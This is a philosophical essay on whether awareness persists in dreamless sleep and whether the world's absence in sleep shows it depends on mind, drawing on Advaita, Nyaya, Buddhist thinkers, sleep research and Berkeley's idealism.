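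Each school's position follows from its view of the self. Both believe that the same self persists through sleep, but Nyaya philosophers think it is a substance that is conscious only when the senses and mind supply it with an object, while Advaitins think it is consciousness itself. As Thompson observes, this difference makes the Nyaya position more flexible. Nyaya could accept occasional moments of awareness in sleep, provided they had objects, but an Advaitin cannot accept even one gap in awareness.

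### The Buddhist objection to a lasting self

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Thompson says that Buddhist philosophers also argued for a subtle awareness in deep sleep, but disagreed with Advaitins about what it was. Srinivasan (2020) describes two Buddhist versions in *Consciousness Without Content*. In the Theravada school, a passive "life-continuum", made up of a rapid series of moments, fills the gaps between active moments of consciousness. In Yogacara, a "store consciousness" flows beneath ordinary awareness and has no "I" in it until another mental process adds one. Scholars disagree about whether either is conscious.

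A Buddhist can therefore accept the whole argument from memory and still deny that it proves a self. Prasad, who constructs a case for the Buddhists, says that for them consciousness is just a series of acts of knowing, each of which arises from causes and gives way to the next. People mistake the series for one lasting thing because they cannot tell the acts apart.

On Prasad's reading, Vasubandhu's account doesn't require awareness in deep sleep. Ordinary consciousness stops, but the tendencies left by earlier experience remain latent. These are enough to explain how the woman can remember her evening when she wakes up.

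An Advaitin will say that someone must be present throughout, or nobody could know that one moment had followed another. But a later moment could carry information from an earlier one, just as the last runner in a relay can know who started the race without having run all of it.

Srinivasan raises a different objection to the Theravada view. If even the life-continuum comes in separate moments, meditators who reach a state without content should find it choppy, but they don't usually report this. The objection is weak because nobody can notice a gap in their awareness while it is happening. A film looks continuous although it consists of still frames. For the same reason, an Advaitin cannot conclude that awareness is unbroken because it seems so.

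### Thompson's defence

Thompson defends a more modest conclusion than the Advaitins. Many scientists define consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep and returns when we dream or wake up. He argues that researchers should investigate whether consciousness always disappears in dreamless sleep instead of making this true by definition, since people may be aware in some kinds of dreamless sleep.

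Thompson begins with the experience of waking up. He quotes a passage from Proust in which the narrator wakes in the middle of the night and for a moment doesn't know where he is or even who he is. The narrator has only a bare sense of existing. Thompson thinks that people who wake like this still know at first hand that they have just been asleep.

To explain how, he borrows the idea of retention from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Retention is the mind's hold on what has just passed, as when someone listening to a tune still has the last few notes in mind. As she wakes, the woman might hold on to the end of her sleep in the same way.

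Thompson accepts that people are often wrong about their sleep. Patients with insomnia frequently say they were awake when recordings show they were asleep. He also accepts that a person can seem to remember something they never experienced, such as a childhood event they know from photographs. The sleeping body might likewise gather information unconsciously, which seems like a memory in the morning.

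He answers that he needs only the *possibility* of a genuine memory. People can have an episodic memory of an event only if they experienced it at the time. So if anyone ever has an episodic memory of dreamless sleep, that person was aware during it.

This is correct, but the Nyaya philosopher denies that anyone has such a memory, and Thompson has not shown that anyone does. Retention also reaches back only moments, not hours, so at best it is evidence that the woman was aware just before she woke, when her sleep may already have been ending.

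Thompson also considers evidence from brain stimulation. When researchers stimulate a small area of a waking person's brain with an electrical pulse, the response spreads to distant regions and lasts about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the response stays near the stimulated area and lasts about 150 milliseconds. Many neuroscientists conclude that the sleeping brain is too disconnected to support consciousness. Thompson replies that widespread activity may be needed for noticing and reporting an experience, but not for having one.

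That reply leaves open whether awareness continues in dreamless sleep but gives no reason to believe it does. For positive evidence, Thompson turns to meditators. A 2013 experiment found that very experienced Buddhist meditators had more gamma activity, a fast brain rhythm, in non-REM sleep than people who did not meditate, and that those with longer training had more of it. Gamma activity often accompanies conscious thought, so Thompson suggests that the meditators may have kept some awareness while they slept, but the recordings alone do not show that they experienced anything.

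### Windt's bare sense of time

Windt, in *Just in Time* (2015), agrees with Thompson that experience in dreamless sleep is possible, but asks how anyone could detect it. She points out that researchers who trust dream reports also have to trust people who say they were not dreaming, because the discovery that people dream more in REM sleep relied on both kinds of report.

Windt wants to extend the same trust to reports of dreamless sleep, provided researchers ask people what they mean by "I experienced nothing." The phrase can mean that there was no experience, or that there was an experience with nothing in it.

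Windt also describes what an experience with nothing in it might be like. Even in the simplest dream, the dreamer has a sense of "here" and "now". The dreamer may have no body and see nothing, but still seems to be somewhere. Windt suggests that if the "here" goes too, the sense of being a self goes with it, leaving only a "now" that lasts for a while, with no objects and nobody in particular experiencing it.

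She names three places to look for this experience:

- lucid dreams that have lost all their imagery;
- "white dreams", in which people wake up sure that they experienced something but unable to say what;
- insomnia in which people feel awake although the recordings show that they are asleep.

Perhaps some of the insomnia patients correctly remember a sense of time passing and wrongly conclude that they were awake.

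Srinivasan summarises several objections from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger says it is not clear what an empty "now" would be, and that people who describe awareness without content tend to say it had no time in it. He also asks how someone with no sense of self or time could later remember having been in such a state, or how long it lasted.

Windt partly answers this by suggesting that without the self as a point of reference, the "now" may seem to stretch out indefinitely, which people could easily describe as timeless. But this makes her proposal harder to test. If "time was passing" and "there was no time" both count in its favour, it is hard to see what a sleeper could report that would count against it.

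### Twelve people who experienced "nothingness"

In *Nothingness Is All There Is* (2022), Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues asked people to describe such experiences in detail. Of the 573 people who answered an online survey, 38 wanted to be interviewed and clearly remembered an experience from the past month that seemed to fit. The researchers interviewed 18 of them by video and analysed the accounts of seven men and five women.

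The interviews averaged about an hour and a half. Each person first practised by spelling a word in their head and describing exactly what that was like. The interviewer then took them through the sleep experience moment by moment, avoiding leading questions and steering them away from theories about what it meant.

All 12 people described a phase that the researchers call "nothingness". Four entered it when a lucid dream dissolved, five as they were falling asleep, and three just found themselves in it. Most experienced no images or body but knew they were aware. One said there was an awareness, "But there's nothing to be aware of."

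When questioned more closely, people could usually describe something. One reported becoming a sphere of light, and another reported being the void itself. Others mentioned tiny movements, or a sound they felt rather than heard. Ten of the 12 still had some sense of being located in the experience, though they often could not say where.

The account closest to what the Upanishads describe came from someone who reported no sense of self, only a tapping or pulsing. This person recognised it as their own experience only afterwards, which fits the Advaita idea that the waking "I" claims an impression that belonged to nobody at the time. But the tapping was an object of awareness, so even this account does not describe awareness without an object.

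The researchers acknowledge the limits of their method. They did not record anyone's sleep, so they can't say what stage of sleep the participants were in, or even whether they were asleep. The interviews took place some time after the experience, and most participants already knew about this kind of state. One realised while in the void that this was what the interviewer was looking for. Three people who independently sorted the descriptions into categories agreed only moderately.

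These accounts are good evidence that people can have very sparse experiences at night, but much weaker evidence about ordinary dreamless sleep. The woman simply slept, whereas nearly half of these people came to the nothingness from the edge of sleep, and another third from a lucid dream.

### Waking people up to ask

People report white dreams very often in laboratory studies, where researchers can be certain that they were asleep. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (2025), a review of studies that wake people during the night, traces one of the earliest descriptions of white dreams to a 1938 experiment. Josipovic and Miskovic (2020), in *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, cite a study in which people reported them after close to 40% of awakenings from non-REM sleep early in the night.

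A white dream may be an ordinary dream that the person has forgotten, a dream so faint that there was little to remember, or one that had almost no content. Josipovic and Miskovic mention brain recordings that favour faint content. Fast activity in certain regions before a white dream is at a level between those found before a remembered dream and before no dream.

Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) reported the most direct test so far in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*. They recorded the sleep of 44 healthy adults over 196 nights and woke them 1,024 times from N2, a fairly light stage that makes up about half the night.

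| What the person reported | Awakenings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An experience they could describe | 432 | 42% |
| An experience they could not recall | 364 | 36% |
| No experience | 228 | 22% |

As Windt had recommended, the researchers then asked the people who reported no experience whether they had been completely unconscious or had a bare sense of being present or of time passing. On average, people chose each answer about half the time.

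When sleepers say they experienced "nothing", they quite often mean something more than a blank. This is the best laboratory support the Advaitins have had. But people who had just said that they experienced nothing had to choose between two descriptions, and some may have picked "a sense of presence" because the researchers offered it. Individuals also differed a great deal in how often they chose it.

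Another result from the same experiment poses a problem for the argument from memory. People rated their sleep as shallowest when they reported only a sense of presence, and as much deeper after vivid dreams or complete unconsciousness. If the woman who says that she slept well is remembering a bare awareness, one would expect people who report such awareness to feel that they had slept deeply.

An Advaitin could reasonably answer that feeling deeply asleep is different from feeling at peace, and that N2 is not the sleep the Upanishads describe. Thompson also warns that the Indian idea of dreamless sleep does not match any one stage that sleep scientists recognise. But if so, these experiments do not support the Advaitins much either.

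### From some awareness to one awareness

People may sometimes be aware in dreamless sleep, but the Advaitins want to conclude something stronger: that awareness never lapses, that there is only one awareness, and that it is more real than anything that appears in it.

The argument from memory cannot show that awareness never lapses, because it covers only what people remember. Thompson concedes that there may be periods of complete unconsciousness in the night, and that a sleeper may remember only the conscious periods, as if they were continuous. Windt's rule is a more direct objection to the Advaitins, because it implies that if they rely on sleepers who report a bare awareness, they should also believe those who report none.

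They can still say that those sleepers were aware and forgot, like the patients who talked with their hands. Nobody can prove them wrong, but then what sleepers report makes no difference, and the claim rests on Yajnavalkya's word or on defining the self as consciousness. Josipovic and Miskovic defend something very like the witness, an awareness that knows itself and, like a mirror, stays the same whatever appears to it. But even they do not claim that every sleeper is aware. They allow that this awareness needs some minimum level of arousal, and a sleeper might fall below that.

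Thompson finds another argument in Advaita. The woman knows she is the same person who went to bed, and the argument holds that she could not know this if her awareness had stopped completely while she slept. It isn't clear why she couldn't, since her memories of the evening could have lasted in her brain without her being aware of them.

The claim that there is only one awareness has even less support. A series of short-lived awarenesses during the night would leave the woman with the same memory as a single awareness that lasted until morning. And if she and her sister both sleep without dreaming, each remembers only her own sleep. Advaitins explain that memories belong to individual minds and not to the witness. That is consistent, but their evidence for the witness was memory, which suggests a separate witness for each person who remembers.

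An Advaitin might say that awareness without content has no features that could distinguish one person's from another's. But two blank sheets of paper can look exactly alike and still be two sheets. The sisters' awarenesses would differ at least in whose sleep they belonged to, unless awareness does not depend on bodies and minds, which the argument from memory does not show.

To support the claim that awareness is more real than the waking and dream worlds, Advaitins can point out that no later experience could show awareness to be false, because anyone who had that experience would be aware. This proves only that there is awareness whenever someone corrects a mistake, so it leaves open whether there is any during dreamless sleep.

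Advaitins can also appeal to permanence. If the woman's awareness lasted all night while the well came and went, it was more permanent than the well. But a mirror also outlasts the reflections in it, and the face in front of the mirror may be older than the glass. The water beside her bed was there when she fell asleep and when she woke up. An Advaitin who ranks her awareness above the water because her awareness lasted all night would have to show that the water did not.

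## Whether the world's absence in dreamless sleep shows that it depends on the mind

Some Advaitins argue that the world is a product of the mind because it disappears in dreamless sleep. When a woman sees a glass of water while awake or a well in a dream, her mind is active. In dreamless sleep, they argue, her mind stops and there is no world of any kind. When she wakes, her mind starts again and the world returns.

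Gaudapada gives the argument in verse 3.31 of the *Karika*. He says that the mind perceives every object, moving or unmoving, and that people never experience duality (the division between a perceiver and the many things perceived) once the mind ceases to act. The commentary printed in *Mandukya Karika, verse 3.31* calls this an inference by "agreement and difference". It reasons that duality is present when the mind acts and absent when the mind stops, so duality is nothing but the mind. According to the commentary, the mind can stop in deep sleep or when a person withdraws it through knowledge, practice and renunciation.

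The same reasoning appears in the *Vivekachudamani* (1921 translation), a poem traditionally credited to Shankara, though many scholars doubt he wrote it. In verse 170 the poet says that the mind alone makes the world of a dream, and that waking is no different. In verse 171 he adds that nothing exists in dreamless sleep, as everyone knows from experience, and concludes that the mind creates a person's worldly existence.

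Ramana Maharshi, a south Indian teacher who died in 1950, made the argument to his visitors. In *Maharshi's Gospel*, a set of conversations that Maurice Frydman recorded, he tells a disciple that mind and world are both absent in sleep and both present in waking. He calls this an "invariable concomitance" and asks why the disciple, who knows the principles of inductive logic, doesn't use them to decide whether the world is real.

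The argument has four steps:

1. In waking and in dreams, the mind is active and a world appears.
2. In dreamless sleep, the mind is inactive and no world appears.
3. So a world appears only when the mind is active.
4. So there is a world only when the mind is active, and the mind produces it.

### Appearing and existing

The first three steps are reasonable, but they are about what appears, and the fourth is about what exists. The three states support the claim that no world appears without a mind. Concluding that no world exists without a mind requires a further premise.

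The woman could reason in the same way about her eyelids. She sees a garden whenever they are open and none whenever they are shut, but nobody would conclude that her eyelids produce the garden.

Agreement and difference is a good method when someone can observe both cases. To show that smoke depends on fire, a person has to look at a hill without a fire and see that there is no smoke. The woman did not look at her bedroom during dreamless sleep, so she did not see whether the glass was there.

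The *Vivekachudamani* provides grounds for this objection. A note to verse 171 refers readers to verse 121, where the poet reports that everyone says of deep sleep, "I know nothing", which is different from "there was nothing". The translator of verse 171 also adds "for the person asleep" in brackets after "there exists nothing". This makes the verse true, but it no longer supports the conclusion. A modern Advaitin makes the same distinction in Advaita Vision's *The Mind and its Death*, agreeing that people perceive no duality in deep sleep but saying that "clearly this is not quite the same" as there never being any.

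Some Advaitins infer from people's memories of sleep that a witness stays aware all night, and they might say that this witness observes the world's absence. But they also hold that a person sees a glass with the eyes and the mind, and neither works in dreamless sleep. The witness would therefore be unaware of a glass beside the bed even if one were there.

The commentator on 3.31 compares the vanishing of duality to the vanishing of a snake that someone sees in a rope. The comparison fits gaining knowledge much better than falling asleep. The snake can vanish because someone brings a lamp and finds a rope, or because the person looking at it falls asleep. Only the lamp shows that there was no snake, since a person who falls asleep beside a real cobra also stops seeing it. In the same way, dreamless sleep removes the waking world from view but does not sublate it, that is, show it to be false.

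Advaitins distinguish dreamless sleep from deep meditation when they discuss liberation. As Nikhilananda reads *Karika* 3.44, Gaudapada treats deep sleep as an obstacle and tells the student to rouse the mind from it. According to a commentary on the *Vivekacūḍamaṇi*, the power that projects the world is absent in both dreamless sleep and the deepest meditation, but in sleep another power still hides the truth. If so, a person in dreamless sleep is in a poor position to discover what the world is.

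A short calculation gives the same result. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how strongly each of them predicts it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a blank if the glass depends on her mind ÷ chance of a blank if it does not)

A person in dreamless sleep has her eyes shut and her mind at rest, so she would experience nothing whether or not the world depends on her mind. Because the probability of this blank is 1 in both cases, it doesn't change the odds between them.

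### Ramana's further premise

Ramana asks the disciple, if the world exists by itself, "what prevents the world from revealing itself to you in sleep?" He is relying on a standard of reality that would complete the argument, and he states it a little later: the real exists by itself, reveals itself by itself, and never changes. The disciple objects that the world may exist without being conscious of itself. Ramana answers, "Unselfconscious existence is a contradiction in terms."

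By this standard the glass is unreal, since it did not reveal itself during the night. But it is just as unreal at noon, when it is still not conscious of itself and still needs someone to look at it. Anyone who accepts the standard therefore doesn't need the argument from sleep. Someone who thinks that a pebble could lie unnoticed on the far side of the moon will reject the standard, and dreamless sleep gives them no reason to change their mind. When Ramana asks what prevented the glass from revealing itself, they can easily answer that the woman was asleep.

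Ramana also gives a practical reason. He says that unless people give up the idea that the world is real, their minds will always chase it. This may be good advice for someone trying to turn their attention inward, but it isn't evidence about the glass. Tirumalasetti (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Who am I?*, which proposes laboratory studies of Ramana's method of self-inquiry, in which a person traces each thought back to the sense of "I". It calls the step from such observations to a conclusion about reality "contestable", and argues that researchers can assess the method without taking it.

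### The clock and the candle

Suppose a four-inch candle is burning beside the woman's clock at one o'clock, just before her dreamless sleep begins. It burns down an inch an hour. When she wakes, the clock shows three and the candle is two inches tall.

The obvious explanation is that the clock ran and the candle burned during the two hours she slept, even though nothing appeared to her.

Ramana himself tells a story about a traveller who falls asleep in a bullock cart. While he sleeps, the bulls walk and stop, and somebody unyokes them. He knows nothing of this, but wakes up in a different place. Ramana uses the story to illustrate a Self that stays unchanged while waking, sleep and meditation pass before it. Yet the story makes sense only if the cart kept moving while the traveller was unaware of it.

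A follower of Ramana's applied the argument from sleep to time as well. In a verse quoted in Advaita Vision's *Ramana on the deep-sleep state*, he says that everyone's experience in deep sleep, together with that of sages, makes it clear that space, time and causality are unreal. The clock is a problem for this claim too, because two hours could have passed without the woman sensing it, and the clock and the candle both indicate that they did.

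Someone who thinks the candle stopped existing at one o'clock has to explain why it came back two inches shorter. If its new height were random, it could be any of nine heights, measured to the nearest half-inch from zero to four inches. The correct height would occur on one night in nine, and on five nights in a row about once in 59,000 attempts.

An idealist doesn't have to attribute the candle's height to chance. The woman knows how candles burn, so her mind might produce a candle of the right height. But she doesn't know how long she has slept until she looks. And if a draught had made the candle burn faster, and she found the open window only after noticing that the candle was too short, her mind would have had to allow for a window she didn't know about. The more an idealist explains by hidden parts of the woman's mind, the more those parts resemble the independent world they were supposed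 to replace. Berkeley used God as the explanation instead.

Gaudapada would answer that people also find half-burned candles in dreams, where the hours of burning are imagined. That gives someone who wakes to a half-burned candle a reason to wonder whether she is awake now, but no reason to think that, if she is awake, the candle stopped existing while she slept.

### Other people who stayed awake

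Ramana's disciple raises the most common objection, that the world went on existing while he slept, since other people were awake and saw it. Ramana replies that the disciple needed no one else's evidence to know that *he* existed while he slept, and asks why he needs it for the world. Besides, those others can tell him what they saw only when he is awake.

The last point is true, but it does not make their testimony circular. Suppose the woman's sister sat up and wrote down the height of the candle every half-hour. When the woman reads the notes at three o'clock, she learns how tall the candle was at two. Similarly, most people who snore know it only because someone told them in the morning, and they usually accept this as evidence of what happened while they slept.

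The testimony isn't circular, because the woman can count it as evidence without first assuming that the world existed during the night. She can start with an open mind and ask which hypothesis better explains why the notes, the clock and the candle all agree. Her sister, the notes and her sister's memories could still all have come into being at three o'clock, but the notes are much more surprising if that is what happened.

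Ramana's contrast between self and world doesn't show that the world depends on the mind either. Even if the woman knows directly that she existed during the night, and knows only from evidence that the candle did, this difference in how she knows doesn't imply that the candle didn't exist. Ramana himself relies on other people's evidence when he describes a child whose mother feeds him while he is fast asleep. In the morning the child says he had no supper, but his mother and the others know that he did.

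His reply also undermines his own argument. Taggart (2025), in *But Aren't You Actually Aware In Sleep?*, quotes a conversation in which a questioner tells Ramana that he is not aware in sleep. Ramana asks who is saying this now, and answers, "It is the wakeful person. The sleeper cannot say so." But the sleeper cannot say that there was no world either. If we must dismiss a statement about the night because someone makes it in the morning, we must dismiss the second step of the argument along with the sister's notes.

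In *A Sadhu's Reminiscences of Ramana Maharshi*, a follower recalls asking why dreams and waking should be exactly the same. Ramana replied that the follower had these questions only when he was awake, and asked how they could then be valid. By that rule, nobody could validly compare waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep, since people make the comparison while awake.

Inductive logic doesn't allow Ramana to count the reports that suit him and ignore the sister's, even if he is arguing only from his disciple's standpoint. Elsewhere in the conversations, he does describe some of his answers as given from the standpoint of someone who has not realised the Self, but inductive logic applies from that standpoint too.

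The sisters also show that "the mind" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means the woman's own mind, the sisters are a counterexample, because the candle went on appearing to her sister when the woman's mind stopped. If it means any mind, the method has no negative case, because nobody has ever observed a time when every mind had stopped.

One possible reply is to deny that the sister has a mind of her own. In the same reminiscences, a visitor objects that other people all tell him there is a world. The other speaker asks whether those people can exist apart from the visitor's thoughts. That is a fair question, but simply assuming that they cannot is assuming the conclusion.

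### Things that exist only while someone perceives them

Prakashananda, the late Advaitin who recognised only ultimate and mind-dependent reality, held that to exist is to be perceived, so he did not need to infer from sleep that the world is absent. Ramachandran (1968), in *Prakāśānanda*, gives the example of a jug that did not exist before I saw it and will stop existing when I stop seeing it. If this view is right, nothing in the bedroom existed during the woman's dreamless sleep, and the candle she finds at three o'clock is a new one.

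He could also dismiss the sister's notes, because he believed that there is only one self. This makes his position consistent, but few Advaitins were willing to accept its consequences. He accepted that there are really no teachers, and said that a student can learn even from an imagined one.

Prakashananda defended the view by arguing that perception cannot prove that an object is distinct from the awareness of it. As Dasgupta explains the argument, I could perceive that a jug differs from my awareness of it only if my awareness took in both the jug and itself. My awareness would then depend on itself to be known, which Prakashananda considered a vicious circle.

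Even if this is correct, it shows only that perception doesn't settle the question. The jug may be distinct from the awareness although nobody can *see* that it is, and someone might infer the difference from evidence like the candle. Ramachandran similarly objects that Prakashananda offers no positive proof, only a hypothesis modelled on dreams and illusions, and that he overlooks indirect arguments for external objects, such as the one Shankara gives against the Buddhists. Prakashananda attracted no notable following apart from his pupil Nana Dikshita.

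The candle raises another problem for Prakashananda. If nothing existed unperceived, nothing was left at two o'clock to make the candle two inches tall at three. He might refuse to explain this, since he thought talk of cause and effect had no place in Advaita. Or he might say that ignorance lasted through the night and produced the candle again, but then the ignorance would somehow have to carry a record of the wax.

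### Shankara's more cautious use of sleep

Shankara uses dreamless sleep for a different purpose in his commentary on Brahma Sutra 2.1.9, translated in the *Vedânta-Sûtras*. He believed that the world periodically dissolves into Brahman and arises again. An opponent objects that if every distinction disappears when the world dissolves, nothing could explain why a new world with distinctions follows.

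Shankara replies that something like this happens in deep sleep and trance. The soul enters a condition without distinctions, but it has not yet overcome its wrong knowledge, so the old distinctions return as soon as it wakes. He supports this with a scriptural passage about creatures who merge in "the True" without knowing that they have done so.

Shankara's reply assumes only that distinctions can disappear for a soul in sleep and come back. He does not infer that the sleeper's mind had been producing the world. He also compares one person's sleep with the dissolution of everything, which would be odd if each person's sleep already dissolved everything. Ramachandran confirms that Shankara, unlike Prakashananda, accepted that objects exist when nobody perceives them.

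Aphorism 3.2.9 in Vireshwarananda's version of the *Brahma Sutras (Shankara Bhashya)* (1936) points to the same conclusion. It concerns whether the soul that wakes is the one that fell asleep, and the reasons for saying yes include work and memory. A woman who leaves a seam half sewn at night takes it up again in the morning, which suggests both that she is the same person and that the seam was there all night.

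According to Advaita Vision's *Upadesa Sahasri (Part 33)*, a summary of Shankara's *A Thousand Teachings*, reason and experience cannot decide whether consciousness continues through the blankness of deep sleep, so Shankara turns to scripture. That blankness also cannot show whether the world continues.

### What stays the same through the states

Some Advaita texts compare the states without claiming that the world vanishes. The *Panchadasi*, a fourteenth-century manual, begins with the things people perceive while awake, such as sounds and textures. These differ from one another, but the consciousness of them is the same. Dreamed objects are fleeting, unlike waking ones, but the consciousness of them is again the same. The argument from memory then extends this consciousness to deep sleep.

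The purpose here is to find out what a person really is. Barua reports in *Classical Advaitic Definitions of 'Substance' and the Unreality of the World* that Shankara, in *A Thousand Teachings*, says a thing's own nature never ceases while the thing persists. Waking and dreaming come and go while the Self remains, so neither belongs to its nature. The method of presence and absence is used here for the more modest purpose of distinguishing the Self from these states, as one might distinguish the thread of a necklace from its beads. The thread is not any of the beads because it continues past each one, and this reasoning doesn't require the beads to disappear.

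This is a better argument, and the candle is no objection to it, since the wax can burn all night without affecting what the woman is. But it works only if awareness continues in dreamless sleep, which the evidence from memory does not establish. Even if awareness does continue, the fact that something doesn't appear to it still doesn't show that the thing doesn't exist. The woman was not aware of her body while she slept, but it doesn't follow that her awareness existed without her body, which was lying in the bed and breathing.

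A thing can also be distinct from something and still depend on it. A candle flame burning at one o'clock can still be burning at three, after the wax that fed it at one is gone. So the flame is not the same thing as that wax, but it needs some wax to burn.

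## Whether a world needs a mind: Berkeley, Dharmakirti and their critics

Even if dreamless sleep cannot show that the glass beside the woman's bed depends on a mind, other arguments might. Berkeley and Dharmakirti offered some that do not rely on sleep.

Nobody can experience a world unless there is someone to experience it. This is true by definition, and realists accept it as readily as idealists do. It is easily confused with the claim that a world cannot exist unless there is someone to experience it, which does not seem to be true by definition. "There was a glass on the table and nobody ever knew about it" may be false, but it does not look like a contradiction, as "she saw the glass and nobody saw it" does. Berkeley, however, thought that the existence of a glass nobody knew about was a contradiction.

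### The tree that nobody conceives

Berkeley's main argument for idealism, as Kellner and Taber present it, is that sensible things consist of qualities that exist only for someone who perceives them. A glass consists of qualities such as its colour, shape and coolness, so it too exists only for someone who perceives it. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley also gives a much shorter argument. He offers to give up his position if his readers can conceive of even one sensible thing existing outside every mind.

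An opponent answers that it is easy to imagine trees in a park, or books in a closet, with nobody there to perceive them. Berkeley replies that the opponent has merely formed ideas of trees and books and left out the idea of anyone perceiving them, while thinking of them himself the whole time. To meet the challenge, he would have to conceive of them existing while nobody conceived of them, which Berkeley considers a contradiction.

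Berkeley repeats the argument in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), where Philonous speaks for him and Hylas defends matter:

1. Hylas says that he is conceiving of a tree that no mind perceives.
2. Nobody can see a thing that is unseen, and in the same way nobody can conceive of a thing that is unconceived.
3. Hylas is conceiving of the tree.
4. Whatever someone conceives is in the mind.
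5. So the tree is in Hylas's mind, and he has not conceived of one outside all minds.

Hylas surrenders at once. He says that he had pictured a tree in a solitary place and forgotten that he was there picturing it.

Hylas should have held out longer. A painter has to exist to paint an empty room, but there is no painter in the picture. Likewise, Hylas has to exist to think of the tree, but he doesn't have to be part of what he thinks. He can think of a tree with nobody near it, or of a tree as it was a thousand years before anyone thought of it.

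Step 2 seems convincing because it can mean two things. Nobody can conceive of a tree while it is unconceived, but it doesn't follow that nobody can conceive of a tree *as* unconceived. Kearns (2021), in *The Bishop's Church*, cites the philosopher George Pitcher for this distinction and gives the example of a laptop, which its owner can easily conceive of as existing unconceived.

Even if Hylas could not picture an unperceived tree, one might still exist. In the Third Dialogue, Philonous himself allows that many things may exist that no human being can form any idea of, as long as they involve no contradiction. So Berkeley has to show that an unperceived tree is contradictory, and Hylas's difficulty doesn't show that.

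### What it means to be "in the mind"

Bertrand Russell objected to step 4. In *Idealism*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he points out that people who bear a friend in mind have a thought of the friend in their minds, not the friend. He concludes that Berkeley was entitled to say only that anyone who knows about the tree must have a thought of it in mind.

Russell thinks Berkeley missed this because he used the word "idea" for two things: the colour someone sees when looking at a table, and the act of being aware of that colour. The act is certainly mental, so if "idea" means the act, then ideas are in the mind. But Berkeley then applies this conclusion to the colour.

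Russell agrees with Berkeley that the colour a person sees depends on the person's eyes and position as well as on the table. But something can depend on a person's eyes without being mental. He also thinks that the main characteristic of a mind is its ability to be aware of things other than itself, so anyone who says that a mind can know only its own contents has denied this ability without argument.

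An idealist can answer that Russell's distinction fits some cases badly. A headache doesn't seem to be distinct from the awareness of it. This is a good reply about headaches, but Berkeley needs the same to be true of trees, and his short argument was supposed to show it for anything that anyone can conceive.

Whenever we look for an example of a thing that nobody knows about, we find one only by coming to know about it. This fact makes idealism tempting, and in 1910 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry named it the "ego-centric predicament". In *Present Philosophical Tendencies* he describes the idealist's mistake as arguing from the "circumstantial presence of the knower in all cases of things known".

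Neuber (2022), in *Perry, the ‘Ego-Centric Predicament’, and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy*, explains that Perry took the ego-centric predicament to be a difficulty of method that everyone shares. An investigator can list as many known things as she likes and find a knower in each case, but she can't compare them with unknown things to see what difference the knower makes. The predicament therefore supports only the empty statement that all known things are known, not the idealist's conclusion that all things are known. Similarly, the fact that every house in a photograph album was once in front of a camera doesn't show that houses need cameras to exist.

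Dreamless sleep cannot supply the missing comparison, since a sleeper has no more access to unknown things than Perry's investigator does.

Perry's point counts against realists too, since they cannot produce an unknown tree as evidence.

### A modern defence of Berkeley

Kearns rebuilds Berkeley's argument so that it no longer depends on confusing an act with its object, using a proof by the logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch as the model. Suppose that the number of leaves on a certain tree yesterday was even, and that nobody ever knows this. Together these two facts make up a truth that nobody could know, because anyone who knew the first would make the second false. So if every truth can be known, there are no unknown truths.

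Kearns says that someone "distinctly conceives" something when they conceive that it is so and it really is so. The argument then runs:

1. If a sensible thing has or lacks some quality that a mind can think of, a possible mind could distinctly conceive that it does.
2. Suppose there is a tree that no mind conceives.
3. By step 1, a possible mind could distinctly conceive that no mind conceives this tree.
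4. But a mind that did so would be conceiving of the tree, so what it conceived would be false, and it would not be distinctly conceiving it after all.
5. So steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts step 1 has to deny that there are unconceived trees. Kearns finds step 1 plausible even for people who are not idealists, because it requires only that facts about trees be accessible to some possible mind, which could be God's.

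A realist can instead give up step 1, just as the example of the leaves might persuade someone that there are truths nobody can know. Kearns thinks it is unfair to reject the step just to save matter, so Heylen (2023), in *Confusion in the Bishop's Church*, looks for a separate reason. Someone can correctly think that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa without thinking of any particular creature there. In the same way, a realist can think that some trees are unconceived without thinking of any particular tree. Heylen shows that step 1, once its assumptions are explicit, ties the general thought to a particular one. If there are unconceived things, a mind could truly think so only if it could truly think of a particular thing that it is unconceived.

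The philosopher A. N. Prior had accused Berkeley of much the same confusion in 1955. Prior agreed that nobody can truly think, of a particular tree, that nobody is thinking of it. But realists need only the general thought that there are trees nobody is thinking of, and Berkeley had not shown anything wrong with that.

The Europa example is not decisive, because Kearns asks only what some *possible* mind could conceive, and a possible mind could visit Europa. Heylen suggests that a region of space and time cut off from ours might contain things that nobody here could form a particular thought about. An idealist who believes in God will deny that any region is cut off from God. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of thought is a good reason to doubt step 1, and a realist can accept the distinction without first assuming that matter exists.

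Kearns's conclusion is also too weak to establish idealism. If the argument works, every tree is conceived of by some mind. Many realists already accept this because they believe in a God who knows everything. But they think God knows about the trees because the trees exist. To reach idealism, Berkeley has to show that a tree exists *because* a mind conceives of it.

### Real fires and dreamed fires

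Dreams play only a small part in Berkeley's case. In section 18 of the *Treatise* he says that dreams and fits of madness show that people could have all their present ideas even if there were no bodies outside them. In section 42 he answers the objection that things we see miles away cannot be in the mind. He replies that things in dreams also look far away, yet everyone agrees that they are only in the mind. Like Vasubandhu's examples, these show that we could have our experiences without external bodies, but not that there are no such bodies.

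Berkeley did not think that life was a dream. He insisted that the things he saw and touched really existed, and that he denied only the "matter" that philosophers had put behind them. In sections 29 to 33 he separates real things from imagined ones in three ways:

- **Will.** A person can picture a fire or stop picturing it as she likes, but when she opens her eyes in daylight she cannot choose what she will see.
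- **Strength.** The ideas that come through the senses are stronger, livelier and more distinct.
- **Order.** They follow one another in a regular way, which people learn from experience and call the laws of nature. This is how they know that food nourishes and fire warms.

Ideas with these marks have "more reality in them", but they are still ideas. In section 41, Berkeley considers the objection that being burned is very different from dreaming of it, as anyone can discover by putting a hand in the fire. He agrees that real fire differs from dreamed fire, but replies that real pain also differs from dreamed pain, and nobody thinks real pain could exist outside a mind.

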